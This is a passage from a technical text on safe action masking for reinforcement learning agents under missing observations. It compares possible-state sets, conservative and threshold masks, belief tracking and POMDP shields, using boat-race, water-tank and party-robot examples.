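The mask, however, only has to determine whether the robot may serve Ana now, so it doesn't have to monitor that formula. A verifier that checks the whole run needs three states for the formula: "not yet", "served" and "served twice". The third is the error state that rules out a cluster. The mask needs only the first two, because it withholds the action that would lead to the third. In general, "take action a only when φₐ is true" is a safety formula about the whole run, while φₐ itself is a formula about the past, and its value can change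 from false to true or from true to false.

The state "served" is also permanent, and the definition of a cluster excludes states with a permanent verdict. A mask designer can drop this exclusion, because the correctness argument requires only that the true state is still in the cluster after the gap and that the next event takes every state in the cluster to the same successor. The set of all the monitor's states always meets the first requirement. Recovery then depends on whether there is a restoring input, which is a reading of all the fluents that takes the monitor to the same state regardless of its previous state.

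Suppose a mask permits an action only if p has held at every step so far, written H p. Its monitor has two states, "kept" and "broken". A reading in which p is false leads to "broken" from either state, so it is a restoring input. A reading in which p is true leaves the state unchanged. Readings after a gap can therefore establish that the action is forbidden, but never that it is permitted. The formula ¬r S m, "no use of r since the last m", has restoring inputs for both outcomes. Any reading with m makes it true, and any reading with r but without m makes it false.

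### Recovery in the three example rules

In the boat race, the permitted moves depend on which checkpoint the boat entered last. A reading that shows the boat entering any checkpoint restores the values of all four formulas, whatever the mask missed before, but a reading on an ordinary cell restores none of them. Loss-tolerant monitors and possible-state sets perform equally well here.

The valve part of the water tank's φ_open, *close* → Y *close* ∧ YY *close*, depends on how many steps in a row the valve has been closed. Its monitor has four states, 0 to 3, where 0 means the valve is open and 3 means it has been closed for at least three steps. The formula is true in states 0 and 3. An "open" reading leads to 0 from every state, so it is a restoring input. A "close" reading raises the count by one, up to 3. It isn't a restoring input, but three in a row lead to 3 from any state.

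In the following trace, the valve closes at step 0 and stays closed, and the mask misses the reading at step 1.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | close | missing | close | close | close |
| Formula on the full trace | false | false | true | true | true |
| Possible states | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Verdict from the possible-state set | false | unknown | unknown | unknown | true |
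| Loss-tolerant monitor | false | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The possible-state set recovers at step 4, two steps after the agent could in fact have opened the valve. The loss-tolerant monitor returns to "?" after every "close" reading, so it does not keep count of them, and it recovers only when the valve opens. If the mask forbids opening while the verdict is "?", the valve stays closed permanently. The tank can then run dry, so a method for handling missing readings can cause a violation of the water-level rule.

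Even the shorter delay matters, because the 4-litre limit for closing the valve assumes that the agent can reopen it after three seconds. If the missing reading is the third one after the valve closed, permission to reopen comes three seconds late, and another 3 litres can flow out. To allow for one missing reading, the designer would have to raise the limit to 7 litres.

At the cocktail party, the only restoring input for "Ana has had a snack" is a reading in which the robot serves her. If the mask forbids every serving that might break the rule, the robot can't serve her and the uncertainty remains. Ana may then never get a snack, even if she had not had one before the gap.

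### What the mask can learn from its own records

A record of the agent's actions can fill many of these gaps. If the robot chose to move at the missed step, it served nobody, and Ana's state is unchanged. If it chose "serve", the mask can usually infer whom it served, because it permitted the action based on a previous reading that showed a particular guest in the robot's cell. If handing over food always succeeds, the mask can mark this guest as served. If the handover sometimes fails, only this guest could be either served or unserved.

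The exception is a serving permitted without identifying the guest, as with Ana and Ben in their matching costumes. After a missed handover, the record shows that one of them has had a snack, so the mask can't permit a snack for either until the record shows which one.

For the valve, a record of actions can replace the readings, since the agent's last choice determines the setting. Even the list of actions that the mask offered can help determine the setting. In the trace above, the mask withheld "open" at step 0, so the valve can't have opened at step 1. The possible-state set at step 1 then contains only state 2, and the missing reading causes no delay. Both inferences assume that the valve does what the agent chooses and that nobody operates it by hand.

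In the boat race, the mask can't determine from a record of moves alone whether a move north reached a checkpoint. It also needs a map of the track.

| Rule | Readings that restore the state | Loss-tolerant monitor | Possible-state set | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat: direction of travel | any checkpoint | recovers | recovers | needs a map as well |
| Tank: three seconds between switches | one "open", or three "close" in a row | recovers only on "open" | recovers on both | replaces the readings |
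| Party: one snack per guest | only "served" | never restores permission | never restores permission | usually fills the gap |

### Choosing between the two kinds of monitor

A possible-state set is always at least as informative as a loss-tolerant monitor for the same formula. When a gap ends, the set contains only states from the cluster. The event that takes the loss-tolerant monitor out of "?" leads from every state in the cluster to the same successor, so it also reduces the set to that one state.

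The reverse can happen in three ways. As with the valve, several readings together may establish a fact that no single reading establishes. An incomplete reading may also rule out an event. For example, a camera that shows the robot at the drinks table, but not what it is holding, still rules out a serving, although the loss-tolerant monitor treats that reading as a lost event. Finally, the formula may be true in every possible state, so the mask can permit the action without determining which state is correct.

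The possible-state set is the better default. A loss-tolerant monitor needs less memory and computation, but the difference is small for masks of this size, and an unnecessary "?" can have serious consequences. The 2017 method remains useful when a designer has checked that single readings restore the state often enough, as in the boat race. Kleene evaluation also handles the valve correctly, because all the values it stores are known after three known readings.

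### Permitting an action on an estimate

When a formula's value is unknown, the simplest response is to permit the action anyway. The mask then permits every action that is permitted on the real trace, so the agent always has at least one action available if a fully informed mask would always have offered one. But the mask may also permit actions that the rule forbids. At the party, for example, the robot could serve Ana a second snack.

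The risk of permitting a forbidden move is acceptable for some rules. Suppose the boat has lost track of its last checkpoint and the mask permits every move. With one ordinary cell between neighbouring checkpoints, any two moves along the track take the boat onto a checkpoint. If the mask can observe this, it recovers, so the boat makes at most two moves in the wrong direction. But even one wrong permission is too many if the rule protects a minor from alcohol.

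A similar choice arises in ordinary shields when the environment does something that the model excludes. In their lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan count the resulting states of the game as safe. Once the model has proved wrong, the shield therefore treats the agent as having won and has no reason to restrict it further. They call this a "debatable choice". Counting these states as unsafe would require the shield to block any action that could lead to an unmodelled event, which might be every action.

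A designer can also permit an action when an estimate passes a threshold. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes such a mask for an agent that, for legal reasons, may choose "off" only a limited number of times. The mask permits "off" only if a noisy forecast of consumption in the next period reaches the threshold. Each agent trained for a million time steps and then attempted 100 problem instances. Without a mask, no agent learned an effective policy at any noise level. With thresholds of 0.80 or more, agents solved considerable fractions of the instances, though the fraction depended on the noise. The mask helps the agent use a scarce action well, but it doesn't guarantee that consumption will be high when the agent chooses "off". Similarly, a safety mask with a threshold could not guarantee compliance.

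Requiring certainty that an action is safe can reduce an agent's reward, even when the agent can observe everything and only the future is uncertain. Alechina and Logan reproduce an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues in which a drone delivers a package between buildings and the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it off course. Shields limited the risk of a collision within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The agent with the 0% limit had the fewest collisions, but it flew the longest route and earned less reward than the other two. Applying such a limit to a missing fluent requires the probability that the formula is true, which the possible-state set doesn't provide.

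### The conservative mask

The conservative mask permits an action only if its formula is certainly true. Let Tₙ be the set of completions of everything the mask has observed up to step n. The mask offers

{a ∈ A(sₙ) : φₐ is true of every trace in Tₙ}

To prove that this mask is safe, suppose the agent chooses a at step n. The mask offered a, so φₐ is true of every trace in Tₙ. The real trace agrees with everything the mask observed, so it is in Tₙ, and φₐ is true of it. A mask with full information would therefore also have permitted a. This holds at every step, so the agent never takes a forbidden action, and it can continue indefinitely as long as the mask always offers at least one action.

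The proof requires that the readings that arrive are correct and that every loss is marked. Otherwise, the real trace may not be in Tₙ. The proof doesn't require a model of the environment or any assumption about how often readings go missing.

With the same observations, no mask can safely permit more actions than one that requires an action's formula to be true in every completion. If a mask permitted an action whose formula is false in some completion, and that completion were the real trace, the agent could break the rule. To permit more, the designer needs information that rules out some completions. A mask is also safe if its evaluation method returns "true" only when a formula is certainly true. Kleene evaluation and the adapted loss-tolerant monitor both meet this condition, but masks based on them may permit fewer actions.

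Research on monitoring expresses the same principle in terms of knowledge. A statement is known if it is true in every history that fits the observations. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor that reports "true" if a property is known to hold, "false" if it is known not to hold, and "?" otherwise. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) likewise describes monitors whose verdicts must be justified by every execution compatible with what they have read. In these terms, the conservative mask replaces the condition φₐ with "φₐ is known".

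The lecture notes also contain an example that is the worst case for such a mask. An agent observes a fluent p, which is true at every step. A secret event s may occur once or never, and leaves no sign in p. The system is called opaque because no observer can ever know that s occurred, which is desirable if s is confidential. But an observer also can't know that s has not occurred, so a mask that had to permit an action only while s had never occurred would forbid it from the first step onwards.

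Opacity has a counterpart in fault diagnosis, which requires an observer to eventually know that a fault occurred. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* notes that both can be checked automatically for a given system. A mask designer could similarly ask, before the agent starts, whether the mask will always regain knowledge of φₐ after a gap.

### When no action is left

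The original mask relies on the assumption that every possible trace leaves the agent at least one permitted action. This assumption is too weak when observations are missing, because each completion of the trace could permit a different action, while the conservative mask needs one action that every completion permits.

The boat race shows the difference. After each checkpoint, the mask permits two moves:

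| Last checkpoint | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| north | east, south |
| east | south, west |
| south | west, north |
| west | north, east |

Suppose the boat enters the west checkpoint and the mask misses the next step. With no map, the mask must allow for any of the four checkpoints being the last one the boat entered. Each case permits two moves, but no move is permitted in all four, so the conservative mask permits none.

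One missed reading has stopped the boat for the rest of the episode. Only entering a checkpoint would resolve the mask's uncertainty, and the boat can't enter one without moving. Waiting doesn't help, because a boat that stands still produces no new events.

Fewer possibilities can also cause this deadlock. If the last checkpoint was either north or south, the two rows have no move in common. If it was either north or east, both rows permit south, so the boat can continue. Any three checkpoints include an opposite pair, so with three possibilities the mask never permits a move.

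The safety proof still holds in a deadlock, since the boat takes no forbidden action. But the environment keeps changing even when the agent has no permitted action. A boat may drift, and a tank continues to fill or drain. The designer therefore has to decide what "no action" means physically and whether that is safe. Avoiding deadlocks requires looking ahead, as a shield does.

### Safe defaults

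One remedy is to give the agent a default action that is safe in every completion. Alechina and Logan describe a related technique, action replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a default or randomly chosen safe one. When observations are missing, the replacement has to be safe whatever the missing observations were, so choosing randomly among the actions that look safe isn't enough.

The party robot already has such actions, because no formula restricts movement, but the tank needs a new action. Suppose the mask restarts after a power cut with no record of the past, and the valve's sensor has failed, but the water gauge works and shows 50 litres. The conservative mask can permit neither "open" nor "close", because the valve may have just closed, in which case "open" is forbidden, or just opened, in which case "close" is forbidden.

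"Leave the valve as it is" solves this problem because it can't break the rule about switching. If the agent chooses it twice in a row, the valve must have had the same setting for three steps, so the mask can then allow both "open" and "close", even though the setting is still unknown. During those two seconds the level rises by at most 4 litres or falls by at most 2, which is harmless at 50 litres. Near the upper or lower limit, the same default could make the tank overflow or run empty.

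The boat has no comparable default. If it stayed still, it would obey the rule but never sail another lap. The designer has to permit a move without being certain that it is allowed, provide more information, or accept that the boat stops.

### Going to look

The agent can sometimes obtain the missing information. The robot could ask Ana whether she has had a snack, or drive to a place where the camera can see her plate. This works if the agent can look without breaking the rule and if there is still something to find. For example, the camera can still see an empty plate after the snack is eaten, but it can't see a handover that lasted one step and is already over.

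A designer can create such evidence on purpose. If the robot stamps each guest's hand when it serves a snack, the mask can use the fluent *stamped_food_g* in place of the event *served_food_g*. Any later view of Ana's hand, with or without a stamp, then restores the state by showing whether she has been served. The rule no longer depends on one reading at one moment, but the robot must apply the stamp every time and guests must not wash it off.

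A mask can allow information-gathering actions and block the others, but it can't make the agent choose a useful one. If all movement is permitted, the robot may ignore Ana. It needs a reason to ask, such as the reward for serving her afterwards.

| Response to "unknown" | Does the agent keep the rule? | Can the agent get stuck? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | only if the formula was in fact true | no, if a fully informed mask always offers an action |
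| Forbid | yes | yes |
| Use a safe default | yes, while the default remains safe | it can always act, but may make no progress |
| Go and look | yes, if looking is permitted | yes, if no permitted action reveals the missing fact |

The mask can respond differently to different actions. It could forbid uncertain servings, leave a valve alone for two seconds, and permit uncertain moves in the boat race, where a mistake does little harm.

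### What remains of the optimality theorem

In the theorem for full observations, the agent sees the pair (s, v), where s is its own state and v is the set of true subformulas. When observations are missing, the agent no longer knows v. The natural replacement is the possible-state set P, which determines what the conservative mask permits.

The theorem also holds for the pair (s, P) if the probabilities of the next agent state and the mask's next observation depend only on s, P and the chosen action. The mask updates P from its old value and the new observation, so the pairs then form an MDP, and the original proof applies with P in place of v. The agent must also be able to observe P, and the mask must always leave at least one action available.

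The boat race can meet the condition. The boat's old and new positions determine whether it enters a checkpoint, and the agent's states include both. If the camera fails independently at each step with a fixed probability, earlier observations don't improve the prediction, so an agent that knows its position and P has all the information it needs. However, the boat race fails the requirement that an action remains, unless the designer removes the deadlock.

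The condition can fail in the party example. Suppose a guest lifts her costume mask, the camera recognises Ana, and she puts the mask back on. The agent's state contains positions but no names, and P records who has had a snack but not who is sitting where. An agent that remembers seeing Ana's face can predict that the guest at this table will turn out to be Ana. An agent that sees only (s, P) can't, so it may choose a worse route. The learning problem is then a POMDP, although the conservative action mask still keeps the robot within the rule.

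Even where the theorem carries over, the optimal policy is only the best among those the conservative mask permits. Every action the mask permits is also permitted with full observations, so this policy can never collect more reward than the best fully informed one, and it can collect much less. The party robot may lose the reward for Ana's snack, and a boat in deadlock loses the reward for every remaining lap.

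## Using a model of the environment to narrow down what was missed

A conservative mask accounts for every way of filling a gap, including ways the environment could never produce. If the water gauge fails for a few seconds, these include traces in which the level jumps from 80 litres to 99 and back. A model of the environment's dynamics rules out such traces. More formulas are then certainly true, so the mask can permit more actions.

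### The water level during a gap

With the inflow and outflow given earlier, the tank's level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. Suppose the gauge shows 80 litres and then fails, and the mask's record of actions shows that the valve stays open. After five seconds, the level is between 80 and 90 litres. The condition *level* ≤ 93 holds throughout this range, so the mask can keep permitting "open" without a reading. The condition is still certain to hold after six seconds, when the level is at most 92, but after seven the level could be as high as 94, and the mask has to withdraw "open".

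The agent then closes the valve, and the level falls by 0 to 1 litre a second. The upper end of the range stays at 94 because there may be no outflow, so the mask can never permit "open" again without a new reading. The lower end drops from 80 by 1 litre a second. After another 77 seconds, it is 3 litres, below the limit of 4 for "close", and no action remains. Without a model, this deadlock would have occurred at the first missing reading. The model delays it until the 84th second, but preventing it requires a working gauge.

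A model also makes it possible to infer one fluent from another. Suppose the gauge works but the valve's sensor fails for three seconds, and the level rises from 80 to 84 litres. The level can rise only while the valve is open, and by at most 2 litres per second, so the valve was open for at least two of the three seconds. If it is closed now, it closed too recently to reopen. A steady level would not have shown whether the valve had been open, because inflow and outflow can cancel out.

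### Tracking the environment and the monitor together

To make these inferences automatically, the mask can track pairs (s, q), where s is a possible state of the environment and q is the monitor's state in that case. Let L(s) be the set of fluents that are true in s. After an action a and an observation o, the new set of pairs is

B′ = { (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) : (s, q) in B, the model allows a to lead from s to s′, and s′ agrees with o }

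The earlier construction built the possible-state set by combining every monitor state with every input that agreed with the observation. Here, the model must also allow the step. The proof of exactness still applies, so B contains exactly the pairs reached by some run of the model that agrees with all observations.

The pairs also remove a limitation of the earlier construction, which treated missing steps as independent. Suppose a log arrives showing that exactly one handover occurred during a two-step gap. If the designer has included the number of handovers in s, every pair with a count other than one can be ruled out. Keeping separate sets for the environment and the monitor would lose the link between the count and the guests served. The set of pairs is larger, however, with up to |S| × |Q| members.

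### Monitoring under an assumption

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) developed this approach for checking running systems. Its formulas can refer to both past and future. The model K can be a detailed description of the system or a single constraint, such as "p occurs at most once". The paper calls K an assumption because a real system may depart from its model, as *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) explains.

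In their method, each observation is a logical formula. The observation "p" means that p is true and everything else is unknown, and the observation "true" means only that a step has passed. The monitor can therefore also handle an observation such as "the robot served Ana or Ben", which Joshi's loss-tolerant monitors would have to treat as a completely lost event.

The verdict depends on which runs of the model agree with all observations so far:

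| Runs of the model that agree with the observations | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one, and all satisfy the formula | true under the assumption |
| At least one, and all violate the formula | false under the assumption |
| Some satisfy the formula and some violate it | unknown |
| None | out of model |

To compute the verdict, the algorithm keeps two sets of states, one from runs that satisfy the formula and one from runs that violate it. Cimatti and colleagues call these sets belief states, although they contain no probabilities. At each step, the algorithm moves every state forward through the model and deletes those that contradict the new observation. If only the "violate" set is empty, the formula is true under the assumption, and if only the "satisfy" set is empty, it is false. If both are empty, no run of the model matches the observations.

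A formula with future operators has a fixed starting point, so its verdict eventually becomes final and the monitor is no longer useful. A reset moves the starting point to the present without deleting what the monitor has inferred. The algorithm merges the two sets, moves them one step forward, and divides them again according to whether the formula holds from the new position. In the paper's example, the formula is "p never occurs" and the assumption is "p occurs at most once". When p occurs, the verdict is "false". After a reset, it is "true", because the assumption rules out another p. If p occurs again, the verdict is "out of model".

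Resets make the method suitable for masks, because a monitor that resets at every step evaluates a past formula at the latest step, which is the value required for masking.

Cimatti and colleagues implemented the algorithm in the model checker nuXmv and tested it on 55 common formula patterns, assuming that a condition s starts to hold at most twice. With this assumption, the monitors could reach a final verdict in some runs for eight formulas on which an ordinary monitor never can. One was "every p is eventually followed by s", which is violated by any p that occurs after s has occurred for the last time. For 15 patterns, the assumption led to earlier verdicts. On 500 random traces of 50 steps each, the monitors needed less than a second per pattern.

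Another test used a modelled factory line where a machine fills bottles with two ingredients at two positions and a hidden fault can make a filling fail. The rule was that every bottle at the third position must contain both ingredients. In one trace, a fault occurred at step 4. The monitor with a model of the line reported the violation at step 6, and the monitor without one reported it at step 10, after the bottle had moved on. These tests measured how much sooner a model lets the monitor reach a verdict, but not how much it helps after observations go missing.

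The time needed to process each observation depends on the sizes of the model and the formula, not on the length of the trace, but it can still be considerable. Tian shows that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, the exhaustive analysis of a system's possible behaviour that runtime monitoring normally avoids. His thesis extends the method to variables with infinitely many values, such as a water level that is not rounded to whole litres.

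### When the assumption is wrong

A model is dangerous if it is too narrow, but not if it is too broad. If the tank's model allows an inflow of up to 4 litres a second when the true maximum is 2, the range of possible levels grows too fast, so the mask withdraws "open" earlier than necessary but remains safe. Cimatti and colleagues state the general principle that, without resets, removing runs from the model can turn "unknown" into a definite verdict, but adding runs cannot.

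Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second and nothing flows out. Starting from 80 litres, the level is 95 after five seconds and 98 after six. The mask's ranges for those times end at 90 and 92, so it permits "open" both times, and the tank overflows in the seventh second. Every verdict was correct under the assumption, but the assumption was false, so the mask was unsafe. A conservative mask without a model would not have made this mistake, because it requires only that readings are correct and losses are marked.

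The verdict "out of model" gives partial protection. If the gauge recovers after five seconds and shows 95 litres, no possible level matches and both sets become empty. Cimatti and colleagues point out that an earlier model-based method by Leucker leaves the verdict undefined in this situation. But the warning comes only when an observation contradicts the model, which may happen after the damage is done or not at all. For example, if the inflow is 3 litres a second and the outflow is 1, the level rises by 2 litres a second, which fits the model.

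A mask also has to treat an empty set as a special case. It normally permits an action a if φₐ is true in every remaining pair, and this condition is trivially true when no pairs remain. A program that applies the test literally would therefore permit every action when the model fails. A reset does not help, because merging two empty sets gives another empty set. The mask could fall back on a possible-state set maintained in parallel without the model. This set still contains the monitor's true state if the readings were correct.

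### From sets to probabilities

A set of pairs treats a one-in-a-million event in the same way as an even chance. If the designer knows how likely each transition and each reading is, the mask can track a belief over the pairs. Write b(s, q) for the probability that the environment is in s and the monitor in q. After the action a and the observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′, q′) = (1/c) · O(o | s′, a) · Σ Tr(s′ | s, a) · b(s, q)

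The sum runs over all pairs (s, q) from which the monitor moves to q′ on reading L(s′). Tr is the transition probability, O is the probability of the observation, and c scales the new values so that they add up to 1. The probability that φₐ holds is the sum of b′ over all pairs in which φₐ is true. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) applies the same rule to entire hidden histories. The probability of a history given the observed trace is the probability of the trace given the history, times the history's prior probability, divided by the trace's overall probability.

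Suppose the robot tries to hand Ana her first snack just as the mask's camera fails. Handovers succeed 90% of the time. The robot then stands still, and a sensor checks the gripper. The sensor reports "holding" with probability 0.95 if the gripper holds a snack and 0.02 if it is empty. The table shows the belief after the handover, after one report of "holding", and after a second.

| Environment and monitor | After the handover | One report | Two reports |
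|---|---|---|---|
| Snack in gripper, "not yet" | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| Gripper empty, "served" | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

For the first report, 0.10 times 0.95 is 0.095, and 0.90 times 0.02 is 0.018. Dividing 0.095 by their sum, 0.113, gives a probability of 0.84 that Ana has not been served. The report changes this probability, even though the sensor detects nothing about the past, because the pairs link the contents of the gripper to the outcome of the handover. If the gripper and the monitor had separate probabilities, the probability of "served" would have stayed at 0.90.

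The example also shows why it helps to track probabilities and not only the set of possible pairs. The sensor can be wrong in either direction, so both pairs remain possible after any number of reports, and a conservative mask based on the set alone would never let the robot try again.

When a reading is missing, the update depends on why it is missing. If the camera fails equally often in every state, O is the same for all s′ and has no effect, so the belief follows the model's prediction. If guests tend to block the camera when they reach for a snack, a dark image is evidence of a handover, and the designer has to include that in O.

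### Threshold masks

A threshold mask permits an action a if φₐ holds with probability at least 1 − d, given all observations and actions so far. With d = 0.01, the robot in the example may serve Ana after the second report but not after the first. With d = 0, the mask permits only actions whose formulas are true in every pair with non-zero probability.

The following bound on violations is a derivation from this definition and does not come from a published test of such masks. Let Xₙ be 1 if the formula of the action taken at decision n is false, and 0 otherwise. The mask offered the action, so the probability that Xₙ = 1 is at most d, given the record up to that point. The expected value of Xₙ is therefore at most d as well. Expected values add up even when the violations depend on one another, so over N decisions

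E[X₁ + … + X_N] = E[X₁] + … + E[X_N] ≤ N · d

The probability of at least one violation is also at most N · d. For 1,000 decisions and d = 0.01, the bound allows 10 expected violations. To guarantee with this bound that the probability of any violation is at most 1%, the designer would need d = 0.00001.

This is a worst case, because actions whose formulas are certain to be true add nothing to the total. A designer can therefore set a budget instead of a threshold. The mask permits an action only if the probability that its formula is false is no greater than the remaining budget, and subtracts that probability when the agent acts. The expected number of violations then never exceeds the budget, however long the run. Once the budget reaches zero, the mask permits only actions whose formulas are certain to be true.

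A threshold can rule out every action. If the boat's last checkpoint is equally likely to be any of the four, each move is permitted in two of the four cases, so it has a 0.5 probability of breaking the rule. Any mask with d below 0.5 then blocks every move and stops the boat.

### What the bound takes for granted

The bound holds only if the mask's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that formulas it assigns a probability of 99% are true 99% of the time. If the mask overestimates these probabilities by up to e, the bound rises to N · (d + e). With e = 0.01, a threshold of d = 0.00001 offers little more protection than d = 0.001.

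Average calibration is not enough, because the agent chooses among the permitted actions. Suppose the mask assigns a 99% probability of following the rule in two kinds of situation that occur equally often, and the true figures are 100% and 98%. The estimates are right on average. But if the agent earns more in the 98% situations and learns to seek them, it breaks the rule twice as often as a 99% threshold allows. Calibration measured before training may therefore no longer hold afterwards.

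The agent may also have information that the mask lacks. Suppose the agent's camera recorded Ana taking the snack, but the mask has no access to that camera and gives "served" a probability of 1%. An agent rewarded for every delivery could learn to serve on exactly these occasions, and nearly every such serving would break the rule. To restore the bound, the mask has to base its belief on everything the agent observes. The conservative mask does not have this weakness, because its proof holds whatever information the agent has.

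Designers rarely know the transition probabilities exactly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) studies monitors for models that give only a lower and an upper bound on each probability. A cautious mask could compare its threshold with the lowest probability of φₐ that these bounds allow.

There is also an objection of principle. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that, when the system's model is unknown, the probability that a run satisfies a formula is defined only if the model was drawn at random from a known distribution, and engineers design systems rather than drawing them at random. The paper assumes only that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. For a mask, the objection matters when the designer is unsure of the model, because a belief computed from a single model leaves out that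 uncertainty.

A threshold on the probability of each fluent cannot replace a threshold on the probability of the whole formula. Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, let formulas contain statements about probabilities, such as a limit on the probability that a drone is in a no-fly zone. They show that a best estimate of the drone's position is not enough, because the estimate can lie outside the zone while the probability of being inside is 10%, or 40% if the position is less certain. But for a rule such as H p, small risks accumulate. If p has an independent 99% probability of holding at each of 100 steps, the probability that it held at all of them is only 37%.

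### Filling gaps with a learned model

Researchers in runtime verification estimated the joint state of a program and a monitor before anyone proposed action masks. Bartocci and Grosu (2013) summarise several years of this work in *Monitoring with uncertainty*. Their traces have gaps because a controller switches the monitor off part of the time to limit how much it slows the program. They model the program as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and each state produces observable events with certain probabilities. A standard algorithm learns these probabilities from complete traces.

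Observed events update the monitor's state and correct the estimate of the program's state while the monitor is on, and the model predicts both states while it is off. The number of missed events is unknown, so the method also needs a probability distribution over the length of each gap. A mask that runs once per action does not need this distribution because it can count the missed steps.

The exact calculation often cost more than ten times as much as monitoring the events would have, which defeats the purpose of switching the monitor off. Bartocci and Grosu describe two cheaper versions:

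- A table computed in advance makes each update fast, but greater accuracy requires a larger table, and the designer must know all possible gap-length distributions beforehand.
- A particle filter represents the belief by a number of samples, called particles, that move through the model at random. The designer can trade accuracy for speed by changing their number, and longer sequences of gaps require more of them.

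Particle filters are poorly suited to strict thresholds. With 1,000 particles, a state with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will usually contain none, so the filter estimates its probability as zero, and the mask would treat a small risk as no risk.

De Leng and Heintz (2019), in *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty*, use an approximation whose error the mask can bound. Their method, progression, rewrites a formula after each step into the condition the rest of the trace must satisfy. For "every p is followed by q within five time units", seven formulas can arise: the original, five versions with a deadline running, and "false". Each formula serves as a monitor state. If a step is only partly observed, the method splits the current formula's probability among its possible successors.

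Large time limits can produce very many formulas, so the program deletes some of the improbable ones and records the total probability lost. The true probability of any remaining formula lies between its computed value and that value plus the total loss. A mask that uses the lower bound stays safe, and the approximation can only make it stricter. In a test with a time limit of 100 units and 20% of the readings missing, the program took 144 seconds to process about 227,000 steps when it deleted nothing. With the tightest settings, it took 89 seconds and lost at most 1% of the probability, while the typical size of the stored formulas fell from 15,706 to 335.

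The method assumes that each step is independent of the one before. It therefore needs no separate environment state, but it cannot use one step to narrow down the next, as was possible with the tank, where a level of 80 litres now implies a level between 80 and 82 litres a second later. De Leng and Heintz also take the probabilities as given and leave learning them to future work.

*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* attaches probabilities to the messages that a protocol allows in each state. In its example, the monitor misses the first message, which could have been either of two, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the monitor misses the next message too, there are four possibilities, with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. If it instead observes a message that fits only the more likely candidate, the paper offers two ways to score the remaining state.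 One counts only the uncertainty from gaps and leaves the value at 0.7. The other, which matches the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models, also multiplies by the probability of the observed message, 0.6, giving 0.42.

A threshold mask needs the posterior probability, which is neither of these numbers. If the agents always follow the protocol, Bayes' rule gives 1. The paper does not raise 0.7 to 1 because the agents may have broken the protocol, but a designer can include that possibility in the model. If agents in the other state send the forbidden message 1% of the time, the two explanations have weights of 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, so the first has a probability of about 99.3%.

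### Paying for a better view

Sometimes the monitor can get missing information by taking an extra reading. Bartocci and Grosu use "peek events", low-overhead readings of part of the program's state at the end of a gap, to rule out monitor states that are inconsistent with the reading. The gripper sensor played the same role for the party robot.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) lets the monitor select what to observe within a budget. The traces have no gaps, but the monitor cannot distinguish certain facts from one another. In the paper's example, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and the monitor cannot distinguish cuts from rust stains, or three types of radiation from one another. The monitor registers a group of indistinguishable facts as true if all are true, as false if all are false, and otherwise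 registers nothing.

If an ordinary monitor does not register a fact, it treats that fact as false. On the test trace, it reported that the rover had found a barrel without a cut and moved on to the next, although both barrels the rover inspected had cuts. Ferrando and Malvone record "known to be true" and "known to be false" separately and prove that every "true" or "false" verdict from their monitor agrees with the full trace. On the test trace, their monitor gave an inconclusive verdict instead of the wrong one. It still discards some information, such as the fact that a barrel has a cut or a stain when a camera detects a mark on it. The observations of Cimatti and colleagues could express that fact as a single formula.

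In the example, telling cuts from stains takes 2 units of budget, and telling the types of radiation apart takes 3. With a budget of 3, a monitor that chose only once which distinctions to make could not determine whether a rule involving both was violated. A monitor that chose again every two steps identified the radiation first and the cuts afterwards, and correctly reported a violation.

The monitor chooses which facts to observe by scoring each one on its position in the formula. Ferrando and Malvone compared scoring schemes on 10,000 random formulas with 100 random traces each. Their best scheme reduced "undefined" verdicts, the least useful outcome, to 1.7%, from 3.0% with a baseline that favoured no fact. But the share of definite verdicts rose only from 45.1% to 45.3%. If the monitor chooses more than once, it removes the parts of the formula it has already decided and scores the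 facts again, but even then the scores do not reflect how likely each fact is to be true. A mask with a joint belief could instead calculate how likely each available sensor's next reading is to raise a useful action above the threshold.

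## Shields computed for partially observable environments

A mask permits an action whenever the action's formula holds, even if the agent will have no permitted action at the next step. A model of the environment makes more formulas certain but does not remove this problem. A shield also checks what the agent can do afterwards. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do this in fully observed environments, and *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) gives the corresponding calculation for POMDPs.

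### Winning regions

A shield for a POMDP tracks the belief support, the set of states to which a belief gives non-zero probability. After an action a and an observation o, the support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : Tr(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

The update requires a list of possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities.

The safety rule is a reach-avoid specification, which consists of two sets of states, AVOID and REACH. The agent must enter AVOID with probability 0 and REACH with probability 1. A support is winning if a single policy based only on observations meets both requirements from every state in the support. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, so the shield can ignore the exact probabilities.

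A winning region W is a set of winning supports. In the support B, the shield permits an action only if the next support belongs to W whatever the agent observes.

Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy works from fewer states. But the union of two winning supports can be losing if they need different actions.

### A rule about the past

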